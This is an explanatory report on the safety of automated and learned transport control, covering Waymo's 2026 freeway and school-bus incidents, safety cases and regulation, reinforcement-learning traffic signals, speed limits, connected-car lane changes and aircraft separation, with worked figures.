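Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The company stopped its freeway service and in June recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. It said in the recall filing that this happened because the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

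After a software update, freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to get past patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and officers had to block its way.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on the state's freeways. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the department, confirmed the order to the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) and called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

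Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It told CBS News that it had also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, and was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 95 per cent reduction is not evidence about how the cars drive there.

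Nobody was hurt in the failures around school buses and roadworks, and Waymo's fleet has had about 840 fewer injury crashes than expected. Even if several of these failures had injured people, the record would still strongly favour Waymo. But the overall figure doesn't show who bears the remaining risk, which in these cases fell on schoolchildren and road workers. In both cases, the same kind of failure also recurred after the company deployed a fix, so its assurances that a fault is gone are weaker evidence than its injury counts.

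### One fault in every car

Cars that run the same software share its faults, which is how seven of them could enter closed lanes on one day.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm its decision, and so many cars asked at once that answers came late.

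Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends ten a minute in total. If a power cut makes 800 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer only 40. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Every car is behaving as designed, and a single car tested at a junction with its traffic lights out would have passed.

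Shared faults also weaken the statistics. The 3/n bound treats trips as independent, but a city-wide power cut affects every car at once. If a fleet drives a hundred million miles in a year with no power cut, those miles provide no evidence of how it would cope with one.

### What a rule could have prevented

The bus failures in the autumn of 2025 are the strongest argument for a formal rule. The cars had stopped or were stopping, so they had recognised the bus. A rule that no car may pass a bus while its stop arm is out, whatever the car's other goals, would have blocked the decision to drive on. Waymo has a layer that checks paths against traffic laws, but the company has not said whether this rule was missing from it or the layer received the wrong information.

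The same rule would not have helped on 12 January, because the assistant told the car that the signals were off. A stricter version could forbid the car to move until its own sensors also detect that the signals are off. Cars would then sometimes wait behind an ordinary parked bus, and a person could no longer correct a wrong sensor reading.

A rule against entering closed lanes at roadworks would address the first cause in the recall filing, in which the cars gave priority to other hazards. The rule would need an exception for a car that can avoid a crash only by swerving between the cones. It would not address the second cause, because a car cannot apply the rule to a closure it does not recognise. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 pose a similar problem, because a program can enforce "stay behind the police" only after it has recognised that a police car weaving across the lanes is a signal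 for everyone to slow down.

In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour near a school struck a child who had run out between two cars in a queue, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time. Waymo has stressed how much the car slowed before the impact. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires care where the view is blocked, which limits how fast a car may go. With half a second to respond and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 17 miles per hour needs 7.4 metres to stop. To stop within 5 metres, it would have to drive at 13 miles per hour or less. The formula is simple, but to use it somebody has to decide how close to the car a child might appear.

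The failure during the power cut was one of liveness, meaning that the cars stopped making progress. Another safety rule would not have helped, because a stationary car breaks almost no safety rules. Stationary cars can still be dangerous if they block a fire engine.

### The safety case

Developers combine the mileage and a rule in a safety case, because neither is enough by itself. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe in Austin without a driver, and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. One of these might be that the car remains stopped for a school bus with active signals. That claim would depend on at least four others: that the sensors recognise the lights and the arm, that the planner never overrides them, that remote assistants answer correctly, and that someone will notice if any of this fails. Tests on recordings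 can support the first of these four, a proof can support the second, and audits can support the third. Citations from school districts bear on the fourth.

With the argument written out this way, we can see what each repair leaves unfixed. Waymo's November 2025 update addressed the planner, but the failure on 12 January occurred at the remote assistant, so a planner update could not fix it.

Waymo says that it checks each release against a set of criteria to decide whether it is ready, and that its safety case explains why meeting them leaves no "unreasonable risk". It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process. This is sensible, provided that failures without injuries also count against the safety case. The August 2025 release passed the process even though it contained the school bus fault.

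The main American standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the standards body UL first published in 2020 and last revised in 2023. Developers who follow it must write a safety case that addresses the hazards and common errors of reasoning listed in the standard. They must also take measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. UL 4600 prescribes no technology and sets no pass mark, so a developer can use proofs, mileage or both. The standard is voluntary. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when something goes wrong.

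Countries that use the United Nations vehicle regulations require approval first. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention, and part of it is a formal rule. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable.

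No list of formulas could cover every situation a taxi might meet when driving anywhere in a city. A UN working party has drafted a broader regulation for fully automated driving. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the developer's safety management, physical tests, and monitoring in service. The UN forum that adopts vehicle rules was due to vote on it in June 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, which averages over everyone on the road. Nobody has good figures for the distance driven by careful people alone, so Waymo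 cannot compare itself with them directly. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, careful and competent drivers would need to have such crashes about 5.6 times less often than the average driver.

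## Traffic control: signals and connected cars

Traffic signals are easier to protect than driverless cars because engineers can list their worst states. Streams of traffic that cross must never have green lights at the same time, and a junction has a limited number of pairs of lights to check. A learned policy can therefore decide when the lights change while simple equipment in a roadside cabinet prevents conflicting greens. Engineers can't make such a list for cars that exchange data by radio, because their safety depends on speeds, gaps and the human drivers around them.

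### A junction as an agent

In learned signal control, each junction is an agent. Every few seconds, its policy reads how many vehicles are waiting in each lane, which lights are on and how long they have been on. It then chooses a phase, which is a set of traffic movements allowed at the same time. A crossroads might have four phases: north–south traffic going straight, north–south traffic turning across the oncoming lane, and the same two for east–west traffic. Some designs let the policy pick any phase, while others only let it keep the current one or move to the next.

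Cities want shorter travel times, but travel time is awkward to use as a reward because a trip may end many minutes after the light change that delayed it. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that researchers often reward a weighted mixture of traffic measures instead, with no guarantee that this minimises travel time. They propose a much simpler reward based on queue length. If eight cars wait for ten seconds, the queue length summed over that time is 80 car-seconds, which equals the total time their drivers have lost.

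Junctions also affect their neighbours. Suppose junction B is 300 metres beyond junction A and cars travel at 50 kilometres per hour. A group of cars that leaves A on green reaches B about 22 seconds later, so B's light should be green by then. If B's policy observes only its own lanes, it detects the group only when the cars are almost there. Designers can add A's lights and queues to B's observations, give neighbouring junctions a shared reward, or train them with a critic that observes several junctions. A single agent for a whole district would have far too many choices, since 59 junctions with four phases each have about 3 × 10³⁵ joint actions.

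### Large gains in simulation, few trials on streets

In an influential 2013 paper, El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad simulated a traffic-signal system called MARLIN-ATSC at 59 junctions in downtown Toronto during the morning rush hour. Average delay fell by 27 per cent when each junction learned independently, and by 39 per cent when neighbouring junctions learned to coordinate. Coordination also cut travel times on the busiest routes by 26 per cent.

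The measured benefit of a learned traffic signal controller depends on what it is compared with. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller reduced delay in medium traffic by 46.3 per cent compared with fixed timings, but by 34.4 per cent compared with signals that respond to detected vehicles. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) makes a harder comparison, with commercial controllers that include the British system MOVA. In its first experiment, the best learned policy was only slightly better than MOVA. Learned policies did better in later tests, and some that had trained on light, steady traffic still outperformed the commercial systems when demand varied and reached five times the training level.

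These results come from simulators. Few trials have tested jointly trained signals on real streets, and *The Real Deal* (2022) reviews the obstacles to deploying learned signals. One well-known street trial of cooperating junctions, the SURTRAC pilot, reduced travel times by about a quarter at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Each SURTRAC junction calculates a schedule from the traffic it detects and shares that schedule with its neighbours. The junctions do not learn by trial and error, so the pilot supports cooperation between junctions but did not test reinforcement learning.

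### From the policy's choice to a green light

The policy sends its choice to a signal controller, which switches the lights using fixed timings that engineers have set for the junction. A minimum green time keeps a light from changing back almost at once. The yellow gives drivers time to stop, and the all-red period that follows lets the last cars clear the junction.

Engineers calculate how long a yellow light should last from drivers' speed, reaction time and braking. A driver travelling at 13.9 metres per second who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs a yellow of 1 + 13.9/(2 × 3) = 3.3 seconds. Drivers too close to stop comfortably can then reach the junction before the light turns red. A 5-metre car needs another 1.8 seconds to clear a junction 20 metres wide.

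Suppose the north–south light has been green for four seconds when the policy chooses to switch to east–west, where a long queue has formed. If the minimum green time is seven seconds, the change proceeds as follows.

| Time since north–south turned green | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4.0 s | The policy chooses east–west; the controller keeps north–south green |
| 7.0 s | The minimum green ends and north–south turns yellow |
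| 10.3 s | Every light is red |
| 12.1 s | East–west turns green |

The light turns green 8.1 seconds after the policy selects it. The wait is longer if someone has just begun to cross alongside the north–south traffic, because the north–south light then stays green for about 18 seconds. This allows seven seconds for the walk signal and about 11 seconds to cross a 12-metre road at 1.07 metres per second, a common American design speed.

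The controller could fail and turn both directions green. American signal cabinets therefore contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. A programming card records which lights may be on together. A 16-channel monitor has only 120 possible pairs. If two conflicting lights stay on for about half a second, the monitor uses relays to disconnect the controller and make the signals flash until a technician resets them. In that time a waiting car barely moves, but one approaching at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres.

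The fixed timings work like a shield, and the flashing signals are a simple backup controller. Neither depends on how the policy learned, so engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument. Adding junctions doesn't complicate the argument either, because each cabinet has its own monitor. The argument still makes the modest assumptions that the card matches the junction, the wiring is correct and the relays work. The guarantee covers only the lamps, so it can't stop a driver from running a red light.

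### Crashes and delays that the timings allow

A policy that obeys every timing rule can still cause more rear-end crashes by changing the lights more often. When a light turns yellow, drivers three to six seconds away may either brake or carry on, and a driver who brakes may be hit from behind by one who expected to continue. On a road with 600 cars an hour, an average of half a car is in that range at each yellow. With two phases of 45 seconds each, the road has about 40 yellows an hour, so about 20 drivers an hour face the decision. Shortening each phase to 15 seconds raises that to 60.

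If the reward counts only vehicles, a policy can also increase it by keeping pedestrians waiting at the kerb, and some of them will cross on red. A maximum waiting time prevents this, but engineers have to add it. The crossing time also protects only people who walk at about the assumed speed. In the example, someone who sets off at 0.7 metres per second just as the walk signal ends would still be about half a metre from the far kerb when cross traffic gets a green light 16.3 seconds later.

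Queues can spread from one junction to another. A single lane 150 metres long holds about 20 cars. If the junction behind it releases 30 cars while the light ahead is red, ten have no room, and some may stop in the middle of the junction and block cross traffic. A policy rewarded only for shortening its own queues gets no reward for holding those cars back. The queue becomes dangerous if it reaches a railway crossing or a fire station.

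False data can produce the same result even when every lamp works correctly. A broken detector that always registers a waiting car can keep turning the light green for an empty road. Chen and colleagues showed in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018) that an attacker sending false messages from a single vehicle could make traffic 23.4 per cent slower than it would be without the system. That system used a hand-designed algorithm, but a learned policy that relied on the same messages would face the same threat.

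Most studies would not reveal these harms. *MTLight* (2024) evaluates its method by average travel time and cites five earlier studies as precedent. In *Self-learning adaptive traffic signal control for real-time safety optimization* (2020), Essa and Sayed instead trained a single-junction controller to reduce conflicts, meaning encounters in which two vehicles would soon collide if neither changed course or speed. Using traffic recorded at two junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, they estimated about 40 per cent fewer conflicts than with ordinary vehicle-actuated signals. The controller needed data from connected vehicles, but about half the benefit remained when only 30 per cent of vehicles were connected. Like other near misses, these conflicts are only an indirect guide to injuries.

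### Speed limits from jointly trained agents

Speed-limit signs provide stronger field evidence about multi-agent learning than traffic signals do. In March 2024, agents trained together in a simulator began setting the limits at 67 points along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the system, which lowers the limit on the approach to slow traffic so drivers don't reach it at full speed.

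As with signals, fixed rules limit what the policy can do. The software prevents the policy from choosing speed limits that the road authority does not permit, and further checks can override its choice. Up to 98 per cent of the policy's choices were not overridden.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) covers the first six months and about 28 million trips. On a 4.2-mile stretch with 276 cameras, the researchers could follow individual vehicles and check whether drivers had received a warning before they reached slow traffic. The crash rate was 26 per cent lower in preliminary figures. That result is for the whole sign system, which a hand-written algorithm had run before, so the learned policy may account for only part of the drop. Still, the system has a record of daily use on public roads, which most multi-agent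 systems lack.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

A separate experiment took place on the same motorway from 14 to 18 November 2022. Dense traffic often forms stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* describes how the experiment tested this idea with 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues.

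*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) makes clear that the learned policy came from single-agent training, although many cars took part. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the training in detail. In a one-lane simulator, the lead car replayed recorded drives from Interstate 24, followed by one learning car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The learning car observed its own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and delayed reports of traffic further along the road.

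The reward penalised fuel use by all 25 cars behind the leader, so the learning car could not save fuel by making those behind it use more. It also penalised harsh acceleration and gaps that were too large or too small. Lichtlé and colleagues then put eight copies of the policy, which did not communicate with each other, among 200 simulated vehicles. Fuel savings exceeded 15 per cent on drives with strong waves. The larger gaps reduced the number of cars the road could carry, and the waves partly returned when other drivers could change lanes into those gaps.

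In this simulated version, the policy chose an acceleration directly, and a fixed failsafe could override it. The failsafe brakes at 3 metres per second squared when

gap ≤ 6 × [v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − u],

where v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. If both travel at 30 metres per second, the minimum gap is 30 metres. Lichtlé and colleagues chose these numbers by judgement, and stopping distances show their limits. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 metres. The car behind needs 150 metres at its permitted braking rate, so a 30-metre gap is 64 metres too short. The failsafe helps in ordinary traffic but does not guarantee that the car can handle an emergency stop.

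On the road, the learned policy had less direct control. It chose the target speed and following gap for the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which kept its own radar and still handled acceleration and braking. The policy could set an unhelpful speed, but the cruise control still responded to the car in front. A person supervised from the driver's seat.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports that the field data suggest energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. It is hard to know how much learning contributed, because the team tested controllers based on mathematical models as well as AI over the five morning rush hours (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) found that a single car in one of the four lanes also reduced swings in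 speed with a hand-designed controller.

The test could not have shown much about crashes. If each car had driven 100 miles every morning, the fleet would have covered 50,000 miles in the week. Cars in America average about ten times that distance between police-reported crashes, so even an ordinary fleet would probably have had none.

### Lane changes among connected cars

The Interstate 24 policy only chose how fast a car should follow the one ahead. Cars changing lanes need a gap both ahead and behind, and researchers have trained them to find one together by sharing their positions and speeds over radio. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche simulated a slip road joining a motorway. A jointly trained policy chose when to change lane or speed, and a barrier function kept each car at least half a second behind the one in front.

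A car could start a lane change only if it would have a safe gap from the cars ahead and behind in the new lane. If the gap became unsafe halfway across, the car returned to its original lane. Cars with this protection had no crashes in the 100 test episodes at each traffic level.

| Traffic | Crashes without protection (mean) | Crashes with protection | Speed without protection | Speed with protection |
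|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 2–6 cars | 6.3 | 0 | 27.70 m/s | 28.36 m/s |
| Moderate, 4–8 cars | 5 | 0 | 27.32 m/s | 26.54 m/s |

A run of 100 episodes without a crash is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3 per cent. Hegde and Bouroche left out traffic with more than eight cars because it might offer too few safe chances to change lane. Their tests also had no human drivers, and every radio message arrived instantly.

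Keeping the half-second gap also depends on the brakes. At 28 metres per second, the gap is 14 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car can manage only 6, the rear car needs about 16 metres more to stop, even if it reacts at once, so no permitted action would preserve the gap. The optimisation that selects a safe speed includes a slack term, which lets it break the safety limit, with a large penalty, when it cannot find a solution. This keeps the software running, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

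In the earlier paper *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, Hegde and Bouroche argued that assuming the worst of every neighbouring car makes cars too cautious. They proposed that cars decide in a set order, so that each could take account of the decisions before it. The later system went back to assuming the worst, which avoids the need to agree on an order.

### When another driver breaks the rules

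In *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) added a dangerous driver to their simulation. The driver ran a red light in front of three connected cars at a junction, and braked suddenly on a motorway. The hardest test had ten vehicles close together: five connected cars, four unconnected cars and the one that braked. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision.

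| Test | No barrier-function check | Check and radio | Check, no radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light runner | 20% | 94% | 44% |
| Sudden braking | 2% | 90% | Not reported |
| Sudden braking, ten vehicles | 0% | 78% | 48% |

When nobody drove dangerously, the protected cars had no collisions at the junction or on the motorway. The check helps, but a system that crashes in 22 per cent of difficult runs does not have a safety guarantee in practice. One reason for the crashes may be that the check uses a car's distance from vehicles ahead and behind in the relevant lanes, which poorly describes a car arriving from the side. If no action passes the check, the car makes an emergency stop, but there is no proof that stopping is safe with another vehicle close behind.

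Radio messages made a large difference because they revealed the red-light runner before the cars' own sensors could detect it. The safety argument therefore also depends on the radio. If the radio fails at a blind junction, the chance of a collision-free run drops by half, even with the same barrier function.

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained agents with delayed messages and then tested three on one-tenth-scale model cars. The cars drove on a small three-lane road and an oval track, each with zero, one or two obstacles. They had no collisions when they used both the barrier-function check and radio. Without the check, they had one to three collisions in every set-up, and without radio, they had one collision in each set-up with an obstacle.

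In 50 simulated episodes, the full system again had no collisions, while the version without the check had 42. A third version had 28. It seems to have had the check but not the full communication system, although the paper's descriptions of it conflict. The hardware test is useful because it includes real sensors and delays. But the target speed in training was 3.6 kilometres per hour, or walking pace, and testing a model car at that speed provides little evidence about how tyres and brakes perform on a motorway.

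### Platoons that include human drivers

In a platoon, vehicles follow one another closely in a single lane. In *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) simulated a leading car with seven followers, two of them trained jointly and five driven by simulated people. They wanted the two trained cars to protect the human drivers as well as themselves.

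In one test, the car ahead of the first car with a learned controller braked at 3 metres per second squared for four seconds. Without a barrier function, the cars with learned controllers crashed, although a platoon that used only an ordinary model of human car-following did not. Adding the barrier function prevented the crash and nearly doubled the range of braking strengths and durations that the platoon could handle without crashing.

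In another test, a human driver behind both learned cars accelerated by mistake. The two learned cars sped up together to make room, and the range of survivable mistakes grew by nearly 70 per cent. Mobileye's rules never require a car to speed up to make room, which avoids conflicting duties. Zhou and colleagues settle such conflicts by letting the program relax the limits that protect human-driven cars, with a penalty for doing so, while keeping the limits that protect the learned cars. The platoon as a whole therefore has a weaker guarantee than the learned cars.

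Cars with learned policies also have to predict what human drivers will do. Zhou and colleagues use past prediction errors to set a margin meant to cover the error 99 per cent of the time, but a tired or drunk driver may behave unlike anyone in those data. The method also assumes that human-driven cars broadcast their position and speed, which most cars on the road do not do.

### Traffic systems under the EU AI Act

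The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Makers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight, and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not require proof that a system can never reach an unsafe state, so test results and fixed safeguards can both support compliance.

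These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Some learned signal policies may fall outside the category. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A conflict monitor performs a safety function but normally contains no AI. The learned policy is there to reduce delay, and its maker could argue that the monitor and fixed timings prevent any failure from causing harm. That argument is weaker where a bad choice could back traffic up across a railway line, and weaker still for policies that control speed-limit signs meant to warn drivers of stopped traffic.

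For learned control inside a car, the Act mostly leaves detailed requirements to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they add to those rules.

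## Keeping aircraft apart

An airliner cannot stop in the air the way a car can usually stop on the road, so someone has to decide which aircraft passes first many miles before their routes cross. Air traffic controllers do this today by giving instructions to pilots. Researchers have trained simulated aircraft to make these decisions among themselves, while ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed in advance.

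### Loss of separation and the billion-hour target

For controllers using radar, the usual minimums between aircraft at cruising altitude are 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) horizontally and 1,000 feet (305 metres) vertically, and each pair has to meet only one of them. A loss of separation is a joint state in which a pair meets neither. Two airliners 4 nautical miles apart at the same height may be in no immediate danger, but treating this state as unsafe leaves time to correct it.

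*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) distinguishes a conflict, which is a predicted loss of separation, from an actual loss of separation and from a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. Other papers use "conflict" for an actual loss of separation, and drone studies often set the near-collision distance at 100 metres.

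The reasoning behind aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours appears in American and European guidance on certifying airliners. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system failure per ten million hours. They assumed an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

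The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and the 100 is a round guess. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot confirm this level of reliability. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets a similar limit for collisions in airspace where cruising aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart in height. Loss of vertical separation there should cause no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

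### Learning when to slow down

In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) trained simulated Boeing 747s to stay at least 3 nautical miles apart. Thirty aircraft entered a sector a few minutes apart and had to stay on fixed routes. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft chose its slowest cruising speed, its fastest, or its current one. All the aircraft used copies of one neural network, which learned from their combined experience. An aircraft lost reward when another came within 10 nautical miles, and lost the most when another came within 3.

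Separating aircraft by changing their speed takes a long time. Suppose two airliners on routes that cross at right angles would reach the crossing together. To keep 3 nautical miles apart, one has to arrive about 7.9 kilometres behind the other. If it slows by 10 metres per second, it takes 13 minutes to fall that far behind.

Brittain and Wei tested the trained policy in 200 episodes on each of two layouts. On the layout with two intersections, an average of 29.99 of the 30 aircraft got through without losing separation. On the layout where two routes merged, all 30 did in every episode. Brittain and Wei describe the first result as resolving 99.97 per cent of conflicts, but the figure is the share of aircraft that got through. The average and spread match one pair of aircraft coming too close in just one of the 200 episodes.

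If each aircraft spent half an hour in the sector, those 200 episodes covered about 3,000 flight hours. Brittain and Wei claim a "safety guarantee" but give no proof. They suggest alerting a human controller to cases the policy cannot resolve.

In that version, each aircraft observed only its three nearest neighbours. The nearest aircraft may matter least, because it may already have passed the crossing. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, added an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It gives neighbour i a score zᵢ and then a weight of

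exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Three neighbours with scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 79, 11 and 11 per cent. The network adds up the neighbours' data in these proportions, so it can handle any number of aircraft.

After 100,000 training episodes, the new policy had no loss of separation in 200 test episodes in two of three sectors. Its result in the third is again consistent with one pair of aircraft losing separation. In one of the first two sectors, an average of 1.2 aircraft per episode lost separation under an older version limited to the five nearest neighbours. The researchers also sent up to 100 aircraft through each sector without retraining and found no drop in performance, but the aircraft entered at the same intervals as before, so the test was longer without the traffic being denser.

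### Near-collisions per flight hour

Aziz and Wei designed their policy for aircraft that can hover, such as air taxis. They trained it on about 75 days of simulated traffic on two routes that crossed at random angles, then tested it on new layouts. Their preferred network averaged 0.002 near mid-air collisions per episode of up to 20 aircraft. A larger network averaged 0.001, but its aircraft spent 70 per cent longer in loss of separation, so the choice between them depends on which measure matters more.

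Two companies that share an airspace may not want to share their policies. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten delivery drones from each of two companies over Frisco, near Dallas. The routes were about 10 kilometres long, with two merges and a crossing. The two fleets trained separate policies at the same time. Drones broadcast their positions and speeds but kept their policies private. In some tests, one company's drones were slower and had shorter-range sensors. The last column below is a rough calculation from the average mission times.

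| Policies of the two fleets | Drones | Near-collisions per episode | Flight hours per near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written | Different | 0.77 | 3 |
| Both learned | Different | 0.22 | 12 |
| One learned, one hand-written | Different | 0.006 | 390 |
| Both hand-written | Same | 0.53 | 3 |
| Both learned | Same | 0.30 | 8 |
| One learned, one hand-written | Same | 0.14 | 12 |

Most near-collisions between learned fleets involved one drone from each company. A learned fleet did better when the other fleet followed a hand-written policy, probably in part because that policy stayed the same during training. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the remaining near-collisions arise in dense traffic, where one drone's manoeuvre confuses or delays the responses of others.

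Many near-collisions would not have ended in contact. Even if only one in a thousand did, two learned fleets with different drones would collide about once in 12,000 flight hours, or about 80,000 times as often as the billion-hour target allows. Under the same assumption, Aziz and Wei's preferred network would have about one collision in 2.5 million hours, or 400 times the target rate, if an average episode has ten aircraft flying for half an hour each. The comparison is strict because the target is for airliners full of people, and Sharifi and colleagues deliberately crowded the routes.

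Separation is only the first layer of protection. A collision-avoidance system that resolved 99 per cent of the encounters that separation failed to prevent would cut the collision rate a hundredfold if the two layers failed independently, but an error in position data could cause both to fail.

### When reported positions are wrong

Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, which can shift a drone's measured position by tens of metres, and an attacker can send false signals. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode, with position errors chosen to hide danger. They compared two ways of protecting a policy that had been trained in a multi-agent setting with accurate positions, without retraining it.

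Both methods assume the worst case the data allow. Suppose two drones appear to be 150 metres apart along a straight route, but each position may be wrong by 30 metres. They could be 90 metres apart, less than the required 100. One method checks the policy's chosen action against a barrier function at that worst-case distance and replaces the action if it fails the check. The other gives the policy the worst-case distance as its input and lets it choose the action.

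Replacing actions made almost no difference, while correcting the input cut near-collisions by 90 per cent. The barrier check covered only the next second, in which a drone could change its speed by just 2.6 metres per second. If all three possible actions failed the check, the filter picked the least bad one, so it provided no guarantee. The policy had learned to respond earlier than that. Zongo and Wei conclude that such a policy does better with corrected information than with a hand-designed override. Their correction also lacks a proof, and it works only if the assumed error is large enough.

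All these results come from simulators, and there is no public evidence that a jointly trained separation policy is in daily use. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in shared airspace near Dallas. Their software keeps flights apart by exchanging flight plans, a simpler method than the one Sharifi and colleagues simulated for nearby airspace.

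### ACAS X: advice from a table

If separation fails, an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS, the long-serving system, uses hand-written rules. The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed it, with versions for airliners, large unmanned aircraft and small drones.

Engineers computed ACAS X's advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 1,000 points and a new warning costs 10. At the moment the aircraft pass each other, a state costs 1,000 if they are too close and nothing otherwise. For each state one step earlier, the program considers every possible piece of advice and averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. It stores the cheapest advice and its cost, then moves back another step:

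J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c is the immediate cost of advice a, and P is the probability of each next state s′.

If staying silent leaves a 2 per cent chance of a near-collision, the expected penalty is 20 points. A climb that reduces the chance to 0.1 per cent has a penalty of 11 points, 10 for the warning and 1 for the remaining risk, so the program stores "climb". If silence leaves only a 0.5 per cent chance, its penalty is 5 points and it is the better choice. The program needs no trial and error because the engineers supply the probabilities. But because it minimises the average penalty, it leaves a small chance of collision wherever avoiding it would take too many warnings.

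### Proving that the advice is safe

Researchers have therefore analysed separately which advice can never lead to a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem from this work in the form

(init ∧ L) → [(((advisory; ?L) ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

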